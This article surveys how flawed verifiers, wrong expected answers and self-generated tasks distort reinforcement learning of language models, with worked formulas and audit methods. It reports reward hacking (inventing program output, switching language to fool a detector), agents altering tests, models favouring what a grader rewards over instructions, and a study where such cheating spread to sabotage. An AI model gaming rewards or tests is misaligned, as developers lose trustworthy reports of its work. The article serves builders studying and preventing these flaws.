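| Accepts any answer containing the word "python" | Fell to almost zero |

The repeated false fails did surprisingly little harm because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered them. When the verifier rejected English, it initially rejected nearly every right answer. One model learned to reply in Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both could then learn arithmetic, although a developer would not want either habit. Models can adapt this way only if the verifier accepts some form of right answer. If it rejects every correct result on a class of tasks, the model can learn nothing from that class.

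The repeated false passes were worse. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, the false-pass rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 training steps. Almost every run then earned the same reward, so learning stopped.

The two trigger words had different effects because the models used them differently. A model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start of an otherwise normal calculation. A model rewarded for "python" wrote some code, made up its output and gave that as the answer, so training encouraged it to abandon arithmetic.

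Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with *conditional advantage*, the advantage a perfect verifier would have given each run, averaged over the runs that show the behaviour. In a group of eight with three right runs, each right run has a true advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. If the behaviour appears in two right runs and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (2 × 1.29 − 0.77)/3, or about +0.60. If the behaviour appears only in wrong runs, its conditional advantage is −0.77.

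In repeats of the experiment with many three-token sequences as triggers, the outcome depended on the conditional advantage and on how often the behaviour occurred before training.

| Rewarded behaviour | Common before training | Rare before training |
|---|---|---|
| Usually goes with right answers | Accuracy stops improving early | Behaviour spreads with the right answers, and accuracy stops improving early |
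| Usually goes with wrong answers | Accuracy collapses | Behaviour becomes rarer and does little harm |

The verifier's overall error rate was a poor predictor of how well the trained models did. In another experiment, the researchers halved the range of approximate answers that the verifier accepted, so that it took only those above the right answer or only those below it. The verifier made fewer errors at the start, but the trained models did worse, especially the larger one. The one-sided reward probably taught them to overestimate or underestimate systematically.

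These results suggest that in the log task, a verifier that accepts counts off by one or two would limit how accurate the model becomes. A verifier that ignores the counts could do more damage, because the model could learn to invent them instead of counting. A builder can assess the risk before training by running the starting model and checking which wrong results pass, how many do, and whether the model skipped the work to get them.

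The *Beam Model Technical Report* supports the same approach in a full training pipeline. It uses a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning and its advantage under the reward to predict how the behaviour will spread. It applies the same equation to the reward itself, which rises in proportion to how much rewards vary within a group. With one constant fitted on a single run, predicted and actual gains in reward had a correlation of 0.79 across 318 runs. However, a model can also gain reward by exploiting a flaw.

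### Three experiments with different answers

Egashira and colleagues chose their errors to make the effects easy to see. Experiments with more realistic flaws disagree about how much they matter.

**Wrong expected answers.** *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) re-examined a claim that a model could learn mathematics almost as well from entirely wrong expected answers as from correct ones. At least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the software had failed to recognise the same answer in a different form. Zhu and Kang removed these problems and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the remaining 12,769.

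A model trained with only wrong expected answers scored 9.0 points lower on the benchmark MATH-500 than one trained with correct answers. It did no better than a model rewarded just for putting its answer in the required box. With half the answers wrong, the score was more than 3 points lower, even with five training methods designed to be more stable or to resist errors. The gap grew with the share of wrong answers and was already about 1.5 points when 10% were wrong.

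The wrong answers came from the model's own earlier mistakes, so it could easily produce them again. When trained on them, it received an average reward 149% higher than a model trained on the correct answers. A high training reward can therefore mean that the tasks contain the same mistakes the model makes. This is a particular danger when a model trains on tasks written by itself or a closely related model.

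Zhu and Kang also tested errors made by people. They took 600 tasks from BIRD, a set of tasks that involve turning questions into database queries, and found and corrected errors in 372 of them (62%). Five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original tasks than when trained on the corrected ones. A method that adjusts the rewards for random errors did not consistently help, presumably because these errors are not random.

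**Tests that check too little.** Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained models on 250 short Python tasks, using either the original tests (about three per task) or a stronger set (about 105 per task). Everything else was the same, including the starting model, random seeds and computing budget. Zhang fixed the main analysis and the criterion for a harmful effect before running the experiment, so neither could be chosen to suit the results.

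After 400 training steps, the model trained with the stronger tests scored 0.20 points higher on unseen tasks. The 95% upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set for a negligible effect. Results for two other small models were also below this limit.

The weak tests did reward wrong programs. About 15% of the rewarded runs failed the stronger tests. Zhang audited all 2,821 of these failures for the first model and found real bugs in 48%. Most of the others failed because of faults or arbitrary conventions in the stronger tests. Roughly 7% of the rewarded programs were therefore wrong, close to the rate Rajan found among passing SWE-smith runs.

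In 12% to 14% of the groups with a passing run, every run that passed the weak tests failed the stronger ones, so training rewarded only suspect programs in those groups. Yet the share of rewarded runs that were suspect stayed about the same, at 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Training two of the models for 800 steps showed no growth either, although a rise of four percentage points would probably have gone undetected in one of them.

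The models were already making these mistakes before training. On 9 of 11 tasks that kept producing false passes, the same characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' accepted wrong programs as among the trained models'. On the task with the most persistent false passes, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the model had not settled on one trick. These exploratory analyses fit the view that the weak tests mostly failed to correct existing mistakes rather than teaching new ones.

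The 0.20-point gap is less reassuring than it looks. Training with either set of tests improved the models by only about 2 points on the unseen tasks, and the data are consistent with a loss of 0.75 points, about a third of that gain. The models also had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones may be better at finding and repeating shortcuts.

Zhang and colleagues studied generated websites in which missing buttons, broken links and contradictory records made some tasks impossible to complete. Checks and repairs raised the share of tasks that could be completed from 48.6% to 94.8%. The researchers then trained a small model, with fewer than 10 million parameters, to operate the websites.

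The model reached 58.7% success on unseen websites after training with the full method. Without the check that a task can be completed, only 75.6% of the tasks were possible and the model reached 38.5%. The share of usable tasks fell by a fifth, but the success rate fell by about a third, more than the drop in usable tasks alone would suggest.

One possible reason is that the model earned partial reward for progress towards the goal, so it could still earn reward for useless steps in an impossible task. The training method also differed. It scores each action against the model's own estimate of how well the run is going, instead of comparing a group of runs, and failures caused by broken websites can distort that estimate.

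The rewards mattered nearly as much as the websites. On fully checked websites, removing credit for progress lowered success to 42.6%. Models trained on raw websites also did poorly, but part of the full method's advantage comes from its better reward.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Flaw | How common | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egashira and colleagues | One shortcut passes on every task | Sometimes rare at first, later in nearly every run | Early halt or collapse |
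| Zhu and Kang, mathematics | Expected answer is wrong | 50% or 100% of tasks | More than 3 or about 9 points lost |
| Zhu and Kang, database queries | Human errors in the expected query | 62% of tasks | 5.7 to 12.1 points lost |
| Zhang | Weak tests accept various wrong programs | About 15% of rewarded runs | 0.20 points lost, at most about 0.75 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Task cannot be completed | 24% of tasks instead of 5% | 20 points lost |

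The flaws differ in whether they reward the same habit across many tasks. In the arithmetic experiments, the word "python" earned a reward on every problem, so each success strengthened the same habit. In Zhang's tasks, an incorrect program that passed the tests on one task was usually no use on the next. This would explain why repeated false passes were destructive in the arithmetic experiments but nearly harmless in Zhang's, even though each verifier consistently accepted the same wrong results.

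A task with a wrong expected answer rewards one wrong result and rejects every correct one. Weak tests usually still accept correct programs, so Zhang's models could learn from those programs whenever they appeared. The time-zone mistake in the log task counts as a wrong expected answer because the verifier rejects every solver that converts the times correctly.

The flaws were also much more common in some experiments than in others. Zhu and Kang's largest losses come from sets in which at least half the tasks were wrong. With 10% wrong answers, their loss of about 1.5 points is much closer to the largest loss consistent with Zhang's data.

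The size of a loss also depends on how much the model could gain. The arithmetic models had 70 points to gain, and the small code models gained about 2. A flaw that halves the benefit of training removes 35 points in the first case and about 1 in the second. Comparing the share of the improvement lost would be fairer than comparing points, but some of these experiments lack the figures needed.

Given these results, the most urgent flaw for a builder to fix is one that rewards the same shortcut across many tasks, even if few runs use it at first. Tasks that reject all correct work are the next priority. Scattered false passes on individual tasks look less harmful, at least to small models in short training runs. An estimate of the overall error rate does not distinguish between these flaws.

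### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

All these experiments measured whether a model became good at its task. Rewarding a false pass can also change how the model behaves elsewhere, particularly if it got the reward by cheating.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on synthetic documents that described ways of cheating on programming tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic that were open to this kind of cheating. The model learned to get rewards without doing the work, and it also began to misbehave in ways that training had never rewarded, including cooperating with malicious users and attempting sabotage.

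The wider misbehaviour seems to have depended on how the model interpreted the cheating. When the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. One explanation is that rewarding a model for acts it regards as forbidden teaches it to be the sort of model that does forbidden things.

A later experiment, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, used reinforcement learning without the preparatory documents. The model learned to cheat in particular situations and sometimes found new ways to cheat on unfamiliar tasks. But its behaviour changed little when it wasn't trying to get an easy success or reward. The documents may therefore have been necessary for the broad change in the earlier experiment, although the two experiments also used different models and tasks.

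Scattered false passes like those in Zhang's experiment are probably less dangerous in this respect. A program with an unnoticed bug is a failed attempt to do the job, and Zhang found no signs of deliberate cheating in the accepted programs. Zhang did not test whether training on them changed the models' behaviour elsewhere. Some agents in Li, Wang and colleagues' experiment altered the tests, which is closer to what Anthropic studied. Developers should count such runs separately from honest mistakes, even if both earn the same undeserved reward.

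### Why varied tasks can favour reward-seeking

Besides particular forms of cheating, a model can learn the more general strategy of working out what the verifier will reward and doing that, whatever the instruction says. Researchers call this *reward-seeking*. On a sound task, it produces the same result as following the instruction, so successful runs alone do not reveal it.

Varying the tasks discourages shortcuts that work on only one kind of task, but it also favours strategies that work on every kind. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 runs. If all of them involve log files, habits specific to log files have 10,000 chances to be reinforced. If the runs are split evenly across 100 kinds of task, a habit specific to one kind has only 100 chances, while a strategy of finding out what the verifier accepts still has 10,000.

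*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) gives a mathematical framework for such effects, measuring which pressures during training make a trait more or less common. It predicts that more varied training with the same amount of compute favours strategies that work across environments. Reward-seeking and careful instruction-following are both such strategies, so variety alone does not determine which becomes more common.

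In *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training set has enough variety. The boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in the starting frequency requires multiplying the variety by about the same factor. Because the model is simplified, this result doesn't estimate how much variety a real training set would need.

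Experiments on real models have given conflicting results. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of reinforcement learning. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one behaviour and its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in training more often chose the behaviour the grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always produce a measurable shift towards what the grader rewards, but one negative result on a different model is weak evidence about what caused the shift in o3.

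Flawed tasks could affect which of the two general strategies a model learns. When the verifier accepts exactly what the instruction specifies, a model gains nothing by guessing what the verifier checks. When the log task's instruction specifies New York days but its stored counts use UTC days, a model that follows the instruction fails and one that guesses the stored counts passes. One such task teaches little beyond its own quirk, but in a varied set with many different mismatches, the only habit rewarded on all of them is putting the verifier ahead of the instruction. None of these experiments has varied the share of mismatched tasks to measure this effect, but the possibility gives builders of large, varied sets another reason to check that verifiers and instructions agree.

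## How acceptance rules change the mix of tasks over repeated rounds

A rule that accepts some kinds of task more often than others changes the mix of tasks in the training set, even when every accepted task is sound. The change can be modest in one round and very large after several if new tasks are built from the accepted ones.

### One round of selection

If a kind of task makes up a share s of the candidates and the rule accepts a fraction b of that kind, its share of the accepted tasks is

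s′ = sb / B,

where B is the fraction of all candidates that the rule accepts. The earlier formula for the flawed share after filtering is a special case with two kinds of task, flawed and sound.

Yu and colleagues accept a task if at least two of five attempts succeed. Under this rule, a task with a 30% pass rate has a 47% chance of being accepted, and one with a 10% pass rate has an 8% chance. From 500 sound candidates of each kind, the rule keeps about 236 of the easier tasks and 41 of the harder ones, so an even mix becomes 85% easier tasks and 15% harder ones.

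The acceptance rule also changes the share of tasks with any feature correlated with difficulty. Suppose three-quarters of the harder tasks and a quarter of the easier ones involve databases. Database tasks then make up half of the candidates but only 32% of the accepted set, even though the rule does not depend on subject.

Having no such rule also has a drawback, because some candidates may be impossible. The table starts with 1,000 candidates that all passed the basic check.

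| Rule | 30% pass rate | 10% pass rate | Impossible for any solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 450 | 450 | 100 |
| One success in five | 374 | 184 | 0 |
| Two successes in five | 212 | 37 | 0 |

Without a rule, a tenth of the training runs go to tasks that can never earn full reward. The stricter rule removes all 100 of those tasks, but also 413 sound, harder ones. Many of the harder tasks would have been useful, since a group of eight runs on a task with a 10% pass rate contains at least one success 57% of the time. Requiring one success removes the same impossible tasks and keeps five times as many of the harder ones, but it protects less against tasks that a solver passes by luck.

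A builder who keeps the stricter rule can restore the even mix by training on each accepted harder task about six times as often. But 37 repeated tasks offer much less variety than 450 different ones.

Some builders choose an acceptance rule to change the difficulty of the tasks. In *SynthRL*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) started with image-based mathematics questions whose answers were known. They selected questions that a model answered correctly in at least 12 of 16 attempts and had a stronger model rewrite them to be harder without changing the answer. They kept a rewritten question if the first model still reached the original answer in at least 4 of 16 attempts, but at least two fewer than for the original question.

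The average number of successes fell from 15.10 for the selected questions to 6.33 for their rewritten versions. The minimum of 4 successes protects against rewrites that change the answer, but it also removes most of the very hard rewrites. A rewrite with a true pass rate of 10% has a 7% chance of reaching 4 successes, compared with 75% for one with a pass rate of 30%. Wu, Ni and colleagues kept all 8,072 original questions and added the 3,380 accepted rewrites, so the average for the whole set fell only from 9.04 to 8.24.

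### When accepted tasks produce new ones

If accepted tasks become the *seeds* from which a model writes the next round, the effect compounds. Suppose each new task is as hard as its seed and the builder applies the two-in-five rule in every round. The ratio of easier to harder tasks then grows by a factor of 5.8 per round. If the mix starts out even, easier tasks make up 85% of it after one round, 97% after two and more than 99% after three.

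Real task sets may shift more slowly than this. The model that writes new tasks may make them harder than their seeds, and a solver that improves between rounds will pass tasks it used to fail. A builder can also set quotas for each kind of task.

Flaws can spread in the same way. The stored counts in the log task wrongly include an INFO message, and a model might extend that task by asking for separate counts for each service. If it builds on the old script, the new task has the same mistake, and its reference solution still passes the new verifier.

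Let f be the flawed share of the seeds. Suppose a flawed seed produces a flawed task with probability h, and a sound seed produces one with probability m, because the model makes new mistakes too. The flawed share of the new candidates is

g = hf + m(1 − f).

If the acceptance rule passes flawed candidates k times as often as sound ones, the flawed share of the next set of seeds is

f′ = kg / (kg + 1 − g).

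The table starts with 5% flawed seeds and uses h = 0.9 and m = 0.02.

| Flawed tasks pass | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 15 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as often as sound ones (k = 0.5) | 3.3% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Equally often (k = 1) | 6.4% | 10.5% | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| 1.7 times as often (k = 1.7) | 10.4% | 47% | 84% | 85% |

In the middle row, the rule cannot detect the flaws, but the flawed share still levels off because one in ten flawed seeds produces a sound task. If flaws were always inherited (h = 1), the share would keep rising towards 100%. When flaws are rare, each flawed seed leads to about k × h flawed tasks for every sound task from a sound seed. Existing flaws spread if k × h is above 1 and die out if it is below 1, leaving only those the model keeps adding.

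A builder can reduce this number by adding a check that catches inherited flaws, which lowers k, or by correcting those flaws through rewriting, which lowers h. A builder can also use trusted tasks as seeds. If half of the seeds in every round come from a set that people have checked and found sound, the long-run share in the last row falls from 85% to 11%.

### Fifteen rounds of terminal tasks

The largest experiment with this kind of repetition is the recursive pipeline of Li and colleagues, which turned 639 tasks into 37,484. The starting tasks came from TerminalWorld, which is based on recordings of people at the command line. In each round, a model extends the reference solution of an accepted task, adapts the verifier and rewrites the instruction. The pipeline then runs the new reference solution in a fresh container. It repairs a failed candidate at most twice, running it again after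 each repair.

In one series of tasks, the original task was to compare fixed pairs of files with a program called gendiff. The first round moved the list of comparisons into a configuration file. By the fifth round, the solver had to repair that file, and by the fifteenth it also had to correct the input data and reconcile the results with expected counts. The reference solution grew from 10 to 347 lines. The verifier keeps the relevant checks from the parent task, so an error in an early expected value can persist through many later versions.

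About as many candidates passed validation in the fifteenth round (78.0%) as in the first (77.5%). This shows that the pipeline could still produce working scripts as they grew longer. But a steady pass rate is little evidence about flaws that the solution and verifier share. In the middle row of the table above, the proportion of flawed tasks triples over fifteen rounds while the pass rate stays the same.

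A smaller trial shows that new tasks can inherit whatever helped earlier tasks pass. Over three rounds, an average of 74.1% of candidates passed when each round started from newly accepted tasks, compared with 65.9% when every round started from the original ones. Accepted tasks probably have containers and scripts that are easier to extend. New tasks could also inherit shared mistakes that do not interfere with validation.

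Li and colleagues also measured how the wording of the instructions changed, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two collections of text use words with identical frequencies and rises as the frequencies differ more. The instructions' divergence from Terminal-Bench 2 increased from 0.358 in the first round to 0.433 in the last, and their divergence from two other benchmarks also increased.

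This comparison was meant to check that the tasks were not converging on the benchmarks used to test the trained models, and the result suggests they were not. But the researchers did not measure the distance from the 639 starting tasks, so the figures do not show how far the set drifted from them. A greater distance also does not indicate whether the tasks are better or worse, because both new subject matter and unnatural wording would increase it.

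Other measurements show some loss of variety. The first round's tasks descended from 363 of the starting tasks, but only 218 of these still had descendants by the fifteenth round. The median similarity between a task and its closest neighbour in the same round rose from 0.223 to 0.464. The two smallest subject areas, which had three starting tasks between them, disappeared. However, no starting task accounted for more than 0.77% of the last round, and the larger subject areas kept roughly similar shares. Quotas on descendants, subject areas and types of rewriting probably helped.

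In an audit that compared the requirements in task instructions with the checks in their tests, the share of sampled tasks whose tests covered few of the stated requirements fell from 32.8% to 1.2%. Tests that check too little therefore seem to have become less common, although many requirements still had no matching check. The audit did not establish whether the expected values in the tests were correct.

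DeepSeek-V4-Pro's success rate could have fallen because the tasks got harder, because more of them were broken, or both. Its partial rewards suggest that difficulty explains much of the drop. In the first round, 86.4% of its failed attempts passed at least three-quarters of the checks, but in the last round only 1.2% did. One faulty check among 57 would prevent full success but barely lower the partial reward, so the low rewards suggest that the model left much of the work unfinished. However, an early error in the environment or the expected data could also make many checks fail together.

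Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on runs from their own tasks and on five public collections, using the same amount of training text each time. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 41.2% to 46.8% with their runs and to 42.7% with the best of the public collections. Reinforcement learning on all 37,484 tasks raised the score to 49.4%. These gains show that the set contains many usable tasks, but not how the share of flawed tasks changed between rounds. The runs used for fine-tuning were all successful, so they probably came mostly from the easier, earlier tasks. To measure the change directly, people would have to review an equal number of tasks from several rounds.

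### Model collapse

Researchers studied repeated training on generated data before anyone built such task pipelines. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues described *model collapse*, in which a model trained on its predecessor's output gradually loses rare patterns and accumulates errors. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed the same year that this outcome is not inevitable. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) summarises the evidence as showing that collapse is worst when synthetic data progressively replaces real data, and that mixing in real data each round can reduce it.

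A simple example shows why. Suppose a model estimates the average of a population from n measurements. In the first round, all the measurements are real. In later rounds, some or all of them are random draws from the previous model, centred on its estimate. The table gives the variance of the model's error, with the first round's variance set to 1.

| Data used in each later round | After 10 rounds | In the long run |
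|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 10 | Grows without limit |
| All earlier data, including the real measurements, plus new output | 1.55 | 1.64 |
| Half new real measurements, half the previous model's output | 1.33 | 1.33 |

If each round's output replaces the earlier data, sampling error adds 1 to the variance every round. If the builder keeps all the data, the new output in round t is 1/t of the total, so it adds 1/t² to the variance, and the total never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. If half of each round's data is new real data, each round keeps a quarter of the previous variance and adds 1, so the variance approaches 4/3.

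Rare kinds of task are easy to lose. If a kind makes up 1% of a large set, a random sample of 100 tasks has a 37% chance of containing none of it. Once it is missing from the seeds, ordinary rewriting is unlikely to bring it back. Keeping the original tasks available in every round prevents this loss.

Real data is one source of outside information, and a check can be another. Li, Sun and Deng express this with mutual information, written I(X; Z), which measures how much knowing Z reveals about X. Let X be the pattern that the model should learn and Zₜ the model after round t. If each model learns only from the previous model's output, then

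I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ).

The next model cannot contain more information about X than the last one did. If an outside signal S helps select or score the data, the limit becomes

I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ) + I(X; S | Zₜ).

The added term is the information in the signal that the model did not already have. This information makes improvement possible but does not guarantee it. The first inequality does not imply that test scores must fall immediately, since training can make a model better at using what it already knows.

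In a task-writing loop, running the reference solution is an independent check for broken scripts, but it doesn't detect misreadings of the task that the solution and verifier share.

An outside verifier can have errors of its own. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses repeated training on verifier-filtered data and splits the resulting error into two parts. The part caused by the limited number of generated samples shrinks as that number grows, but the part caused by the verifier remains even with more samples.

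Suppose the true average is 10 and the verifier accepts only values between 10 and 14, a range centred on 12. If the model's average starts at 8, filtering first moves it closer to the truth. But in each round the accepted values have an average nearer to 12 than the model's own, so with enough data the model's average passes 10 and ends up at 12. Generating more data makes it settle there more reliably. A verifier with the wrong range can therefore improve the model in the first few rounds and make it worse later.

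A check also stops being an outside signal if it changes along with the data. Li, Sun and Deng trained a model to infer a user's requirements and judge whether replies met them, then repeatedly retrained it on its own judgments. Although the replies stayed the same, the judge accepted fewer of them each time and eventually rejected almost all of them.

### Self-play without an outside check

In *self-play*, models write tasks and train on them in a loop. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of one model. The first learns to write mathematics questions and the second learns to solve them. Nobody supplies the answers, so the solver answers each question ten times and its most common answer becomes the label. Training then rewards answers that match the label.

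The question writer gets the highest reward when about half of the solver's answers agree with the label, which is the solver's majority answer. This encourages questions at the edge of the solver's ability, where the label is also less reliable. On samples of 200 questions, the labels matched GPT-4o's answers 79% of the time in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. A later analysis used a Gemini model as the reference and also tested a version in which one model both wrote and solved the questions.

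| Round | Correct labels, two models | Mathematics score, two models | Correct labels, one model | Mathematics score, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 48.1 | 63.4% | 47.3 |
| 2 | 56.2% | 48.4 | 46.6% | 47.0 |
| 3 | 48.8% | 49.1 | 32.6% | 45.6 |
| 4 | 42.2% | 46.5 | 33.8% | 43.9 |

With two models, the score rose for three rounds and then fell, while the labels got worse even during the rise. Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels alone caused the decline, because models of different sizes began to decline at very different levels of label accuracy. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, got worse after a round in which 70.6% of its labels were correct. The researchers suggest that lost variety or growing biases also contributed.

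Other self-play systems have the same problem with labels. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that label accuracy in VisPlay, a similar system for questions about images, fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), by contrast, label accuracy rose over three rounds of self-training. The model in that paper labelled an existing collection of questions, so no question writer was learning to make them harder.

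Huang and colleagues trained the solver only on questions for which three to seven of the ten answers agreed with the label. They argued that this filter also improves quality, because very low agreement often means a question is ambiguous. Removing it did lower the mathematics score, from 49.1 to 47.4. But a later study found that the filter worsens one aspect of quality.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, repeated the R-Zero procedure and had GPT-5.6-Sol judge whether the questions were valid. A question was invalid if, for example, it lacked a necessary condition or contradicted itself. The valid share fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Only 27.6% of the fifth-round questions that passed the filter were valid. The filter must therefore have accepted invalid questions about 1.7 times as often as valid ones, which is the ratio in the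 last row of the earlier table.

This is probably because an ambiguous question divides the solver's answers much as a difficult one does. The filter removes questions with extreme disagreement but favours those with moderate disagreement, including many that have no correct answer. This also casts some doubt on the reported label accuracies, since a label cannot be right or wrong if the question is invalid.

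To test whether invalid questions do harm, Li, Huang and colleagues trained the same model on two sets of 1,273 questions. The sets shared 766 valid questions. The other 507, about two-fifths of each set, were invalid in one set and repaired in the other. Training on the set with invalid questions barely raised the model's score, from 46.2 to 46.5, while training on the repaired set raised it to 49.9.

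The questions also became more repetitive. The five most common types made up 17% of the training sample in the first round and 69% in the fifth. R-Zero penalises questions with similar wording, so the question writer could avoid the penalty by rephrasing the same problem. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) found that R-Zero's questions became much longer, which made them harder to solve but did not require deeper reasoning. A small amount of human guidance kept the questions' length and variety stable.

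### Keeping the loop stable

Li, Huang and colleagues propose a remedy that checks questions for both validity and repetition. Before self-play, they train the solver to answer valid questions and reject invalid ones, using questions labelled by GPT-5.6-Sol. During self-play, the solver examines each new question nine times, and the software drops the question if most responses reject it. A copy of the original model also compares each question with eight others from the same batch. If any of them poses essentially the same problem, the question writer earns no reward.

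If a fraction p of the other questions pose the same problem, the chance of passing this comparison is about (1 − p)⁸. This chance is 43% when p is 10% and 6% when p is 30%, so common types lose their advantage over rare ones, which can still pass.

With both checks, the model scored 51.9 after ten rounds, its best result. The ordinary R-Zero procedure peaked at 49.1 in the third round and fell to 34.6 by the tenth, well below the untrained model. Scores eventually collapsed without the validity check but declined only slightly without the repetition check. Comparing each question with sixteen others increased variety but lowered the mathematics score, perhaps because it also rejected harder versions of familiar problems.

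The validity judge changes as the solver trains, and this gave a higher score over five rounds than a frozen judge did (51.6 compared with 49.9). The changing judge may have avoided the drift that Li, Sun and Deng observed because a small part of the solver's training data in every round comes from questions that GPT-5.6-Sol labelled. These fixed labels can keep correcting the judge as it improves with practice.

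When a task is a program, running it can replace majority labels. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model writes a Python program and an input, and software runs the program to get the output. In one kind of task, the model must predict the output. In another, it gets the program and the output and must find any input that produces that output. Harder programs do not make these labels less accurate, because the labels do not depend on the solver's ability. Zhao, Wu and colleagues do not report a measured accuracy for each round.

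Before accepting a program, the software checks that it finishes without an error, uses no packages on a list of unsafe ones, and gives the same output in two runs. A program with random output can still pass if the two outputs happen to match. Accepted tasks then serve as examples when the model writes new ones, so a few random programs could lead it to write more.

In a third kind of task, the model must write a program from a short description and some examples of inputs and outputs, and the software tests it on further examples. The outputs still come from running a program, but nothing checks that the description matches that program. A wrong description can therefore mislead the solver, as a wrong instruction can in a terminal task.

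## Auditing and repairing tasks already in use

A task that passed every check on admission can still turn out to be faulty. Software packages change, and a stronger solver may find correct results that the verifier rejects or shortcuts that it accepts. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 after its release and found faults in 28 of its 89 tasks, although people and models had reviewed the tasks extensively beforehand. In 12 of the 28, something outside the task, such as a package or a web page, had changed since release and broken the reference solution. Repeating the basic check would have caught these faults. Another 12 had a mismatch between instruction and verifier, which the basic check usually misses.

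### What a random sample can show

Reading a random sample is the simplest way to judge a set that is too large to read in full. If a share f of the tasks is flawed, the chance that a sample of n tasks contains no flawed one is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for f gives roughly 3/n, which is the upper limit on the flaw rate, at 95% confidence, when the sample contains no flawed tasks.

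| Tasks reviewed | Highest plausible flaw rate if no flaw turns up | If one flaw turns up |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

A set as large as Li and colleagues' 37,484 tasks could contain about 1,100 flawed ones even if all 100 tasks in a sample were sound.

These limits hold only if reviewers notice every flaw in the tasks they check. In the workflow that Buchanan and colleagues used, models examined each task and its past runs. The models flagged 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 that the maintainers eventually repaired (57.1% precision and 71.4% recall). If reviewers miss the same share of flaws, the limit for 100 clean tasks rises from 3% to about 4%.

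Stronger reviewers also find more flaws. Rajan had models try to pass the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without properly fixing the bug. For 8.2% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a change that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference fix on a case in the issue. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 21.8%. An audit's flaw rate therefore means little unless the builder also names the reviewer. Attacks can also overstate the problem. When Sonnet 5.5 could not see any of the reference fix, 28 of the 91 "exploits" that passed (31%) were the reference fix itself.

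An audit should sample tasks the same way training does. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 2.2 million tasks from 147 environments, each a collection of tasks with shared software and scoring code. About 85% of the tasks belong to 22 science and education environments, while industry and infrastructure have only 199 tasks. A random sample of 100 tasks would almost certainly include none of those 199. But the training software picks an environment first and then a task within it, so the small environments matter far more than their task counts suggest.

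If an automated review has flagged suspicious tasks, people should also read some of the unflagged ones. Suppose the review flags 2,000 of 10,000 tasks, and people find 60 flawed tasks among 100 flagged ones and 5 among 100 unflagged ones. The estimated flaw rate is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 5% = 16%. Counting only flaws in the flagged tasks would give 12%. Buchanan and colleagues tried their workflow on 34 random tasks from Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from 29 benchmarks, and had people review all 34. The reviewers confirmed 12 of the 14 flags but also found defects that the models had missed, including a wrong reference answer, a grader whose results varied, and a question with two plausible answers.

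### Warning signs during training

Training produces far more runs than any earlier audit, so it can expose flaws that the audit's sample missed. Each of the following signs of a flaw could also have an innocent explanation, so the developer should read the runs before deciding whether to remove a task.

| Sign | Possible flaw | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward jumps while scores on separate test tasks do not | A shortcut passes on many tasks | The model has learned the training tasks' output format |
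| Many runs end at exactly the same partial reward | A constant or empty answer earns that much | One check is much harder than the others |
| A successful run is far shorter than other successes on the same task | The solver found the answer or fooled the verifier | The solver found a quicker method |
| Every run passes | The verifier accepts almost anything | The task has become easy |
| No run passes | The verifier rejects correct work | The task is still too hard |
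| A reader of the trajectory disagrees with the reward | A false pass or a false fail | The reader is mistaken |

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning on a small budget, mentions a training run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In such cases, Verma first looks at each component of the reward separately and examines the model's behavior. Plotting the reward for each source of tasks also helps, because a jump in reward on one small source barely changes the overall average.

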